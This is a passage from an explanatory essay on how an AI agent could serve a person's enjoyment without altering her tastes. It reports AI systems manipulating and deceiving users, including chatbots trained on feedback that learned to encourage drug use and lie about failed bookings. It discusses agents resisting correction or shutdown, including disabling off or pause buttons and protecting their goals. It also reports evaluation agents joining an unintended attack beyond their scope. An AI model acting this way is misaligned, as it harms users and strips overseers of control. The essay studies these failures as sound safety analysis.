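The conclusion that Ruth is better off retrained, because 81 is more than 50, assumes that a unit of enjoyment before the retraining is worth the same as a unit afterwards. That assumption can lead an agent to overrule a judgement that a person would make both before and after her tastes change. In another of the paper's examples, inaction scores 5 and influence scores 0 under a person's original tastes, while inaction scores 25 and influence scores 20 under her influenced tastes. She prefers inaction by the same margin in both cases. An agent that maximises real-time reward still influences her at every step but the last, because this keeps her in the state where both scores are higher.

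*Final reward* scores everything by the tastes Ruth ends up with, on the theory that people judge best in hindsight. This gives the agent even more freedom. It could play pop for nine days while she enjoys it at only 3 units a day, then retrain her on the tenth. She would have experienced 27 units of enjoyment, but the same ten days would score 81 by her final tastes.

Under *initial reward*, new tastes earn the agent nothing, so it may lock a person into the tastes she starts with. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the agent begins and later loses interest, the agent will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues also describe a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which players come to like whatever task they do. One player starts out enjoying only serving dishes. An agent optimizing for his initial tastes would block his way to the onions, even when adding one to the pot would raise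 the team's score, because he might start to enjoy adding them.

Optimizing initial reward can even push people away from the tastes they started with. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He would never pursue it on his own, but an AI assistant could motivate him to, and once he is a poet, he will hate it. An assistant that judges his life by his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him at it, even though he now scores every step at −10.

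*Privileged reward* has the same flaw if the designer privileges the man's ambition. Every objective of this kind, including coherent extrapolated volition, needs someone to say which tastes are correct. If a designer privileged the tastes of a retrained Ruth, the agent would play pop for ten days without retraining her. The plan would score 90 by the retrained Ruth's tastes but 30 by the tastes Ruth still has.

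*Myopic reward* seems safer because an agent that ignores the future has no reason to change people's tastes for a later reward. It won't give up 5 units of jazz today for better pop tomorrow. But if the retraining programme were catchy enough to give Ruth 6 on the first day, the agent would choose it without considering its effect on her. Clickbait similarly wins a click now but makes people trust the feed less later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems that look further ahead. But looking further ahead can make other kinds of influence worthwhile, such as building an addictive habit. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. One that picks a single video at a time, but ranks videos by expected session length, can end up planning the whole session if its developers keep retraining it on the results.

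*Natural shifts reward* uses the tastes Ruth would have had each day without the agent, so it doesn't hold her to her initial ones. But it doesn't protect the reluctant poet. He would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so pushing him into poetry scores well by his natural tastes. *Constrained real-time reward* protects him because it forbids any influence, but in most of the paper's examples, an agent with this objective does nothing. The objective also rules out influence that people want, and a tutor or a therapy chatbot may be useful mainly because it changes how people think.

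*ParetoUD* is the paper's attempt to allow influence without deciding which influence is good. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". If V(π; θ) is the average total that tastes θ give to policy π, the agent may use only policies that meet this condition:

V(π; θ) ≥ V(π₀; θ) for every θ the person could come to have

Among these policies, it picks one that no other improves on for some tastes without doing worse for others. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible future selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the agent may encourage either career.

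It works badly for Ruth's music. Suppose that without the agent, she would play jazz on five days and pop on five. Her initial tastes score this at 40, and her retrained tastes would score it at 70. Ten days of jazz would score 50 by either set, which is 10 more by her initial tastes but 20 less by her retrained ones. The agent therefore may not switch to all jazz, even though Ruth will never have the retrained tastes unless the agent gives them to her. Playing more pop would lower the score by her initial tastes, so the agent can't change the mix at all.

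### The three readings of "unaltered"

The paper doesn't discuss the enjoyment goal, so expressing the three readings of "unaltered" in its notation requires interpretation. All three can use real-time reward for the continuation clause, while each adds a different constraint for the non-alteration clause.

If Ruth's tastes must never change, the agent maximises Σ R(t; θₜ) subject to θₜ = θ₀ at every step. Real-time reward and initial reward are then equal, because her current tastes are always the same as her initial ones. This removes the dispute over which of her tastes to use when calculating reward, but only because the agent has kept her tastes from changing.

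If the agent merely must not change her tastes, they may follow their natural course. The result is the paper's constrained real-time reward.

If Ruth's tastes may change only in ways she endorses, the objective needs a constraint on how they change. Let E(θ) be the set of processes that Ruth, with tastes θ, would endorse before they begin. The agent maximises Σ R(t; θₜ), but it may change her tastes only through a process that belongs to E(θ) when the process starts. The original model doesn't include E, because its reward functions score situations and actions and can't directly score a change from one set of tastes to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest extending the model to include preferences about such changes.

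Freezing Ruth's tastes and following their natural course lead to different choices when her tastes would change even without the agent. Suppose retraining is no longer available, but Ruth's taste for jazz fades on its own after day five. Jazz then gives her only 2 a day, and classical music gives her 6, up from 1.

| What the agent does | Days 1 to 5 | Days 6 to 10 | Enjoyment as she lives it |
|---|---|---|---|
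| Freezes her tastes and plays jazz | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 50 |
| Lets her tastes drift and follows them | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 6 = 30 | 55 |
| Lets her tastes drift but keeps playing jazz | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 35 |

An agent might choose the third plan if a developer told it to serve Ruth's initial tastes without saying whether to preserve them. By those tastes, playing jazz scores 50 whether or not she still enjoys it, so the score gives the agent no sign of a problem. If Ruth can change the music herself, the agent also has a reason to freeze her tastes. Unless it does, she will switch to classical on day six, which her initial tastes score at only 1 a day, and the total will fall to 30.

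Following the drift does best here because Ruth happened to find something she liked more. If she became depressed on day five instead, jazz might fall to 2 while classical stayed at 1. Following her tastes would then yield 35, while keeping them as they were would yield 50. The constrained objective would forbid the agent from helping her, because her illness is part of the natural course.

The ban on influence is also stricter than it looks, because ten days of jazz will probably make Ruth like jazz a little more, or tire of it. Kanwal and Tran argue that any system that organises what people see and do will shape what they come to want. A usable constraint would have to allow small changes, and someone would have to decide how small. For the enjoyment goal, a sensible objective might forbid larger changes by default, unless they come from processes that Ruth has approved.

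### Which changes are legitimate?

A designer can't tell from scores alone which exceptions to make. In another of the paper's examples, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. While she is tired, she hates the nudges. Once she is energised, she wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired again. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the agent to leave Bob alone, but an objective based only on that structure has to treat them alike. The designer could add whatever makes the two cases different, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could list everything relevant and get people to score it reliably.

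The researcher Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change. One response is to give every self a say. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a person whose values change should weigh together the values of her past, present and expected future selves. In the first music example, suppose the retrained Ruth's tastes get a weight of w and her initial tastes get the rest. Ten days of jazz score 50 by either set, and the retraining plan scores:

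81w + 27(1 − w) = 27 + 54w

Retraining wins if w is above about 0.43. Pettigrew's proposal is meant for a person making her own choices, where it seems fair to count the preferences of the people she might become. It is riskier when an agent chooses for her, because the agent can create the preferences that justify its choice. For example, a stronger programme that made pop worth 30 would win if w were above about 0.09.

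Kanwal and Tran want the agent to judge the whole course of a person's preferences over time. They think alignment is mainly about regulating how AI systems influence that course, which should stay coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation and empowering when the future is uncertain. These conditions count against showing Bob conspiracy theories, because his new preferences would rest on false beliefs, but would probably permit opera lessons.

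These conditions are incomplete, however. To protect a person from manipulation, a designer must already know which influences are manipulative. Requiring coherence might favour a narrow set of tastes over a rich and conflicting one, so an agent could make Ruth more coherent by removing her love of work or of her children. The conditions may also conflict, as when a religious conversion breaks sharply with a person's earlier preferences but has her full endorsement. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, and that people living under inequality may want less for themselves because of it. These are good reasons not to rule out all changes to existing preferences, but an agent could use similar reasons to justify improving someone who hadn't asked for it.

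*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbot conversations, offers a more cautious test. Under this test, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. The test doesn't treat every change as harm. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS loses a skill but isn't disempowered, and people can also defer to others without losing touch with their own values. An AI that replaces a person's judgements with its own risks disempowering her even if it aims to help.

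This definition explains why it is wrong to lie to Ruth about how much she used to enjoy the feed. It is less helpful with the pill, since she could take it with accurate beliefs and then act in full accordance with her new tastes. The judgment then depends on whether those tastes are authentic, and the definition assumes that we can tell. Sharma and colleagues also use "values" to mean deep guiding principles, so their definition might not cover a change from jazz to pop.

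Tomašev and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which assistants hold people's values in place. In their model, each person has an assistant that keeps a record of the person's values. At each step, the person moves part of the way toward values that suit current circumstances, at rate w, and part of the way back toward the assistant's record, at rate α. The assistant updates its record at rate λ. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, and we leave out chance and the influence of other people, the equations imply that the person's values settle at this distance behind them:

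lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Suppose v is 1 and w is 0.5. Without an assistant, the lag is 2. With an assistant whose α is 0.5, the lag is 12 if the assistant updates its record slowly (λ = 0.1) and 4 if it updates faster (λ = 0.5). The assistant holds people back because it is persuasive and works from an old record, even if it has no goal of preserving their values. People in the model also use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so they may keep relying on one that has fallen behind along with them.

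The model gives a reason not to freeze Ruth's tastes, but it isn't based on data from real people, and it assumes that circumstances determine which values serve a person best. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that people ought to adapt, and they note that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. A record that updates faster helps Ruth move from jazz to classical, but it would also help an agent follow her into tastes that a video company had trained her to have.

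None of these proposals gives an agent a test it could apply by itself. Asking Ruth beforehand whether she consents to a process is more practical, because she can answer and the agent can follow her answer. But a developer still has to decide what the agent must tell her first, and what it may do if she is not capable of deciding.

### Evidence that agents learn to influence people

Ruth's music and Bob's conspiracy theories are invented, so they show that an objective can reward influence but not that real systems learn it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work had already demonstrated the incentive to influence users in recommender systems, citing Carroll and colleagues (2022) and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans (2023). In the 2022 simulations, the researchers inferred users'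 preferences from their histories and learned how those preferences change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that it is still largely an open question whether recommenders on real platforms learn to influence users harmfully over the long term.

Williams and colleagues took a small language model that its developer had trained to behave safely, and trained it further as a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave a good rating if the chatbot encouraged him. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking failed, and the user rated the chatbot badly if it admitted this. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage the drug user and to lie about the ticket.

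Most real users presumably don't reward a chatbot for endangering them. The researchers therefore ran the drug setting again with only 2 percent of users doing so. Each conversation began with background about the user, which implied that these few were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It did this even when the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible, so it could identify them from other cues.

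Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect any problem.

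The experiments don't show how common such influence is, because the researchers simulated users who would reward it rather than testing real people. The models were also small, although a larger one with 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The chatbot learned to win good ratings in conversations of one or two turns, which is different from gradually changing what someone enjoys. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. The results are strong evidence that training can teach a chatbot to pick out a vulnerable minority of users, but weaker evidence that it would lead Ruth to love the feed.

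Other experiments studied real people, but measured their opinions and beliefs rather than their tastes. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on a policy issue. They also cite a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would welcome that change, which is roughly the reverse of what happened to Bob.

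Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations between Claude and members of the public. They looked for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships or how to live. In some conversations, Claude told users that a partner was "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the users seemed to send word for word.

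The researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to affect someone, because they couldn't observe what happened to users afterward. Some users did regret sending messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people giving ratings may also have changed, and the data can't show that any particular model was responsible.

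The ratings bear most directly on the choice of an objective. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues think users may have judged only how the conversation felt at the time, or that many people may really want someone else to decide for them. They also tested a model trained to score chatbot answers and favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. It sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

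## Giving the goal to a powerful agent

Suppose Ruth and a developer have agreed that the agent should give her evenings she enjoys, judged by her tastes at the time, and that it may change those tastes only through a process she approved beforehand. They both understand this objective, but the agent still has to connect the words to things in the world, and training has to make the agent adopt that interpretation as its objective. The agent must then keep that objective while it learns far more than Ruth knows. Any of these steps can fail even if the objective is worded exactly right.

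### What the words refer to

The agent has to infer Ruth's enjoyment from images, sounds and keystrokes, much as Ruth infers whether a friend is having a good time. Statisticians call a variable *latent* if it is inferred rather than observed. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people's values are mostly about latent variables in their own picture of the world. People want others to be happy, but a smile is only evidence of happiness and may hide pain. They also care about people they will never meet, whose happiness they will never observe.

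The agent therefore has to find what in its own picture of the world corresponds to "enjoyment" in Ruth's. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem because a word like "enjoyment" seems, to the person using it, to point at a real thing, and the agent needs to know which thing. If the agent adopts Ruth's picture, it also adopts her mistakes and will predict badly, but her word may have no counterpart in its own, more accurate picture. Wentworth's extreme example is someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, not merely to believe that they are. An agent can't bring this about because ghosts don't exist.

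Unlike "ghost", "enjoyment" probably refers to something real, but it may refer to several things at once. Berridge's experiments on rats showed that wanting and liking can occur separately, and liking may have parts of its own. An agent that knew Ruth's brain in detail might find a quick response of pleasure, a slower lift in mood and an absence of boredom, which all tend to occur when she says she is enjoying herself. On an ordinary evening it wouldn't matter which of these the agent aimed for, but it would matter a great deal if the agent were powerful enough to produce one without the others.

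"Altered" is harder still, because it assumes that Ruth already has definite tastes. The students who were unsure whether to pay or be paid for a poetry reading seem to have had no settled taste for it. If Ruth is like them, she has no taste for readings yet that the agent could preserve, and the first one it takes her to will partly create that taste. The agent needs a rule for such cases, and her own definition of "altered" doesn't provide one.

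Asking Ruth to rank possible futures doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds, one of which has a genocide in a distant country. Most pictures of that world don't show the genocide, so she ranks it as highly as a peaceful world. If a news photograph shows a mass grave, she ranks the world low, but the AI may conclude only that she prefers killings to stay out of the news. *The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a later summary, describes the general result as an AI that accepts suffering as long as people can't see it. An agent that learned from Ruth's reactions to previews of her evenings could similarly learn to leave the bad parts out of the previews.

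Ruth could instead rank the agent's actions. She would then have to predict where each action leads, and she might have no concept of some actions, just as a premodern thinker had no concept of genetic engineering. Although she can judge "book the opera", she can't judge a change to ten thousand numbers inside her feed's ranking system, even if that change will determine what she likes next year.

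Some concepts, however, correspond to real patterns. Wentworth points out that an observer can learn a lot about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognise the pattern. Enjoyment may be similar, since knowing that Ruth enjoyed a concert helps to predict what she will talk about tomorrow and whether she will go again. Language models also learn from human writing to use the word "enjoyment" much as people do. But an agent can understand enjoyment and still pursue something else, so training has to tie its objective to enjoyment itself rather than to a measurement that usually correlates with it.

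### Optimising a learned reward

Developers often avoid having to define a goal by training one model to predict how people would judge an agent's behaviour, then training the agent to get high scores from that model. For Ruth's agent, the scoring model could learn from her ratings of past evenings. Nobody would have to define enjoyment, and the model might pick up preferences she has never put into words, such as liking concerts less in crowded halls.

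The score is only a proxy for Ruth's enjoyment, though, and a more powerful agent searches harder for ways to raise it. Suppose ordinary plans for an evening score up to 8, and those scores match how much Ruth would enjoy them. One plan in a thousand scores 10 for a bad reason, perhaps because it flatters her just before she gives her rating. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 1 percent chance of finding one of these. With an equally accurate scoring model, an agent that considers ten thousand is almost certain to find one and will choose it because it scores highest.

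This is *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. A follow-up post, also called *The Pointers Problem*, argues that an approximate version of people's values is almost never good enough to optimise. Even with a perfect model of human judgement, the agent would look for options that seem good to people, and these are not always good. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a formal result by Skalse and colleagues that optimising a proxy can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. It also cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation first improved performance, as measured by a more trusted standard, and then made it worse. Good performance in the agent's first months with Ruth would therefore be weak evidence about how it will do once it is more capable.

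Developers can limit how hard the agent searches, and they can collect new ratings for the plans that the scoring model overrated. Collecting new ratings works if Ruth later recognises the flattery and rates the evening lower. It fails if her tastes have changed, because her new ratings will reflect her new tastes.

### Writing the goal down

A developer could instead write the objective in plain language and train a model to follow it. In one such method, *Constitutional AI*, a model uses written principles to generate training feedback, so people don't have to judge every answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including how they should influence users. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging, and to accept reliance that a person would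 endorse on reflection. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its assistant not to flatter users or steer them toward an agenda of its own.

The enjoyment goal would fit into such a document in a sentence or two. Ruth could read it and object to it, which she can't do with a scoring model. A language model would also understand much of what people mean by the words. If it has read about spiked drinks, it doesn't need a special rule to work out that a pill in the office coffee would change Ruth's tastes without her approval.

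But the model learns from feedback on its behaviour, so the grader has to notice violations. A grader who reads one conversation at a time can recognise a lie or flattery, but not a change that takes a year. Each evening's recommendation might comply with the written goal when judged alone, even though three hundred in a row lead Ruth to love the feed.

Großmann counts written principles among the proxies, because a model must generalise from a limited set of principles and examples to situations that never came up in training. It may then pursue the wrong goal competently, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. For example, "change Ruth's tastes only in ways she approves" and "get Ruth to say that she approves" require nearly the same behaviour from an agent that can only talk to her politely. Training on such cases can't show which goal the agent has learned. The two goals require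 different behaviour once the agent is persuasive enough to get her approval for almost anything.

### An agent that is unsure what she wants

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind assistance games: the agent's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* notes that researchers used to call these games cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. The agent still infers a reward function from what Ruth does, but it also acts on her behalf while it learns, and she can respond to what it does.

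In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple version of this setting to study when an agent would let a person switch it off. Suppose Ruth's agent is considering enrolling her in a year-long opera course. The course is worth +10 to her if it suits her and −15 if it doesn't, and the agent thinks it has a 60 percent chance of suiting her. The agent can enrol her at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the course and let her either accept it or switch the agent off.

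Enrol her at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−15) = 0

Defer to Ruth, if she always decides correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Defer to Ruth, if she decides wrongly a fifth of the time: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−15) = 3.6

Deferring is best in this case even if Ruth makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never loses by deferring to someone who always decides correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. It gains because it learns from her decision. If lightning operated the switch instead, the agent would learn nothing about Ruth from it, and waiting for it could never beat the better of acting and shutting down.

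The agent has less to learn from her decision as it becomes more confident.

| Agent's confidence that the course suits Ruth | Enrol her at once | Defer, if she never errs | Defer, if she errs a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 86% (6/7) | 6.4 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| 95% | 8.75 | 9.5 | 7.45 |

If Ruth errs 20 percent of the time, the agent does better to enrol her without asking once its confidence passes about 86 percent. At 95 percent confidence, it defers to her only if she errs less than about 7 percent of the time. In the kidney study, people departed from their usual answer up to 20 percent of the time on some pairs. An agent that counted such departures as mistakes would often reach 95 percent confidence and stop asking. Ruth's inconsistency would then weaken her control over the agent, as well as making her goals hard to infer.

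Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the agent's belief about the value of an action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The benefit of deferring, compared with the better of acting and shutting down, is:

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value to her rises, averaged over the values the agent considers possible. A correction is a decision that overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is uncertain and the person's decisions track what is good for her. The second is the value that would be lost if her corrections were random. In their example of when deferring would be wrong, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool alone. Only the car knows what it should do, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off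 switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise stresses that the agent can't always trust the person to be rational.

If a developer responds by making the agent very unsure about everything, the agent will doubt what it has learned about Ruth and be unable to pick a good concert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduced the value an agent could provide, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

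The game also assumes that the value of the opera course to Ruth is fixed before she decides. If the agent can influence her tastes first, it could spend six months making her love opera and then ask whether she would like the course. She would say yes, and she would be right given her new tastes. The off switch gives Ruth very little protection from an agent that changes her tastes before it asks, although it gives her some protection from one that has misread her. An assistance game for the enjoyment goal would therefore also need the rule that she must approve any process that influences her tastes before it begins.

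### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group founded by Yudkowsky, think that uncertainty gives people only temporary control. This objection is called the problem of *fully updated deference*. An agent that expects Ruth to know more than it does has a reason to obey her, but it has an even better reason to learn what she knows. Once it has learned everything it can from her behaviour, it has no more reason to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their model, in which the off switch is the only source of information about what the person wants. If there were another source, an agent might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

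Defenders of assistance games reply that this is harmless if the agent has learned correctly. Good parents, they argue, understand a toddler better than he understands himself, and don't obey him when he shouts that he wants to live alone. This is partly right, but understanding what someone wants isn't enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even an agent with perfect knowledge of a person's preferences could choose something she knows to be disastrous, because she may know a fact that the agent lacks. For example, Ruth may know that the opera house's lighting gives her migraines, and the agent may not.

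Another reply is that the agent never finishes learning. This is fairly convincing for the enjoyment goal, because Ruth's tastes change, and what the agent was certain of last year about jazz is out of date. But the agent may also get better at predicting those changes, and it doesn't need to be certain to stop asking, only confident enough.

The objection is most serious when the possibilities the agent considers don't include the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of the dispute for general readers, describes an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour and can learn it from people, but nothing it learns about colours will show it that they don't want paperclips. Similarly, Ruth's agent might be unsure whether she prefers jazz or pop but certain that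 only her ratings matter. If she complained that it was manipulating her ratings, it could only interpret the complaint as information about her taste in music, or as a mistake. After enough evidence, it would be confident in the wrong goal and convinced that she was irrational, so it would have the least reason to defer to her.

Defenders can say that this is a fault in the list of possibilities and that developers should fix the list. Critics can answer that people wanted a deferential agent because they didn't trust themselves to write the list correctly. I think the critics have the stronger argument, though it doesn't show that uncertainty is useless. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the agent they would like instead, which would accept that its whole formula for learning its goal from people might be wrong, and so would let them observe and correct it. The agent can't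 treat this doubt as one more probability in its calculations, because the formula that combines the probabilities is itself in doubt. The article describes this sense of "wrong" as hard to formalise.

### Protecting what Ruth is able to do

The agent could also do without an estimate of Ruth's goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that tries to keep people able to achieve many different goals, whichever of them they turn out to have. It needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, but it forms no belief about which goals they do have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much of the measure from a list of conditions that it should satisfy. With their preferred setting, a person's power is:

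power = log₂ of the sum, over all the goals she might have, of (chance of achieving it)²

The chance is slightly lower for goals that take longer. Suppose Ruth could go to a concert, phone a friend, watch a film or scroll the feed tonight, and would succeed at whichever she chose. The four squared chances add up to 4, so her power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Squaring gives more weight to reliable options. If she had only a one-in-two chance at each of the four, the sum would be 1 and her power would be 0, whereas two certain options would give her a power of 1.

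This measure would rule out some versions of the pill. Suppose a pill made the feed so gripping that Ruth did each of the other three things only half the times she set out to. The sum would fall to 1 + 3 × ¼ = 1.75 and her power to about 0.8, so the agent would have a reason to withhold the pill. A gentler pill, which changed what she enjoys but left her able to do anything she set out to do, might leave her power at 2, and the agent would then have no reason either to give it to her or to withhold it. The agent would have a reason to prevent an irreversible change only if "having the tastes I have now" counted among her possible goals. In that case it might keep both possibilities open by leaving the pill in a drawer where she can take it or not, which is roughly what a respectful friend might do if Ruth understood the pill's effects.

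Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and the square she wanted to reach. The agent didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The result shows that an agent can learn to help without guessing anyone's goal, at least in a world so small that a designer can list every possible goal as a square.

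Their analysis of simple cases suggests that the agent would also avoid overwhelming people with choices, because people who choose imperfectly do worse with a very long menu. For a person who follows the noisy choice rule described earlier, with α at 2, the best menu has about six options. The agent would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order, in case the order was a mistake. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how helping one person can take power from someone else. Heitzig and Potham's agent would accept some of these transfers, because their measure of people's combined power rises when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. But it protects people who have little power. With the settings used in 2025, no gain to one other person who already has at least as much power can justify removing a person's last choice between two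 options.

Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge less welcome behaviors. The agent would probably let Ruth pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive her of its help. If it thought its help was very valuable, or that she was likely to pause it often, it might disable the pause button too. As with the off switch, people would have least control over the agents that judged themselves most useful. The agent might also mislead people about one another when the truth would leave them worse off. For example, it could tell Ruth and a friend each that the other had already agreed to go to the concert, so that both go. If it did research for Ruth, it might gain more power from the results than she did, because it would understand more of them.

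Power also leaves out the first half of the enjoyment goal. An agent that makes many good evenings possible succeeds by this measure even if Ruth spends every evening on the feed. It could increase her power by making the feed easier to leave, but it has no reason to prefer an evening she enjoys to one she doesn't. The measure therefore seems more useful as a limit on an agent that pursues her enjoyment than as a replacement for that goal. Heitzig and Potham (2026) mention using it as a constraint, such as requiring that people's power never fall, but warn that an agent might find no plan that satisfies that rule.

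### Would the agent keep its objective?

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that agents with almost any goal have a reason to protect themselves, because a destroyed agent can't achieve its goal. They have a similar reason to protect the goal itself. An agent that now serves Ruth's enjoyment can predict that it would serve her enjoyment less well if someone gave it a different objective, so its present objective gives it a reason to resist the change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*. The agent would refuse a new objective for much the same reason that Ruth refuses the pill.

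If the developer gave the agent the right objective, the agent's tendency to protect it is useful, because a video company would find it hard to turn the agent against Ruth. But if the objective is slightly wrong, the agent will protect the error, even from Ruth and the developer. An agent that took "enjoyment" to mean the quick response of pleasure would treat any attempt to correct it as an attempt to make it fail.

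The argument depends on the agent having a fixed objective to protect. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks why a very capable AI would have one, as is usually assumed. He calls such a goal a "wrapper". It sits outside all of the system's abilities and directs them, and nothing the system learns can change it. People don't have a wrapper. They plan, prove theorems and play chess for many different goals, and they often welcome changes in those goals. Humans became far more capable than other apes without a fixed goal, so capability doesn't seem to require one. Nostalgebraist thinks that agents with a wrapper are inevitably hard to align, while an agent more like a person might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion.

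People who expect fixed goals reply that unstable ones tend not to last in a powerful mind. When Ruth deletes the app on Monday so that she can't open it on Tuesday, her Monday preference overrides her Tuesday one. An agent that could rewrite itself might do this far more thoroughly, until one goal guided its behavior. A related argument is that agents with inconsistent preferences end up worse off, as the stamp collector did. But Sami Petersen has argued that an agent whose preferences are merely incomplete, meaning it leaves some options unranked, can avoid such losses if it takes account of the options it has already turned down. An agent that ranked neither "keep my objective" nor "let the developer change it" above the other would have no reason to give anything up to prevent the change. We can't tell from these arguments which kind of agent today's training methods will produce.

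An agent could also lose the enjoyment goal without rejecting it. If it keeps learning after its release, its understanding of "enjoyment" will change as it learns more about brains and about Ruth, and the same words may come to refer to something else. It will probably also have other objectives, such as honesty and obedience to its developer. When they conflict with each other or with the enjoyment goal, it might give up one of its objectives. People usually keep their most important values as they learn, but they live for only a few decades, can't rewrite their own brains, and have friends who complain when they change for the worse.

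Above all, the agent's objective needs to keep referring to Ruth's tastes, whatever they now are, and to her control over how they change. The agent's beliefs about those tastes should be easy to revise, and so should its understanding of what "enjoyment" and "tastes" mean. A developer can't just make the objective permanent, because that might preserve a misunderstanding. As long as nobody can check what an agent takes these words to mean, people's ability to correct it seems more important than its ability to protect its goal from every change.

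### How reliably training instils a limit

All of this assumes that training can give an agent an objective. Events in 2026 cast doubt on this, even for limits much simpler than the enjoyment goal. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation scored them. That would fit the worry about proxies, since the agents were studying the measure of success rather than just doing the task.

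According to METR's findings, which Großmann cites, agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack and took part anyway. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that they should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Explaining a rule more clearly won't help much if an agent already understands it and acts against it.

OpenAI then shelved a planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Testing revealed the problem before the public could use the model. But staying within an authorised scope is a narrow requirement that a developer can write down in advance and investigators can check against a record of the agent's actions.

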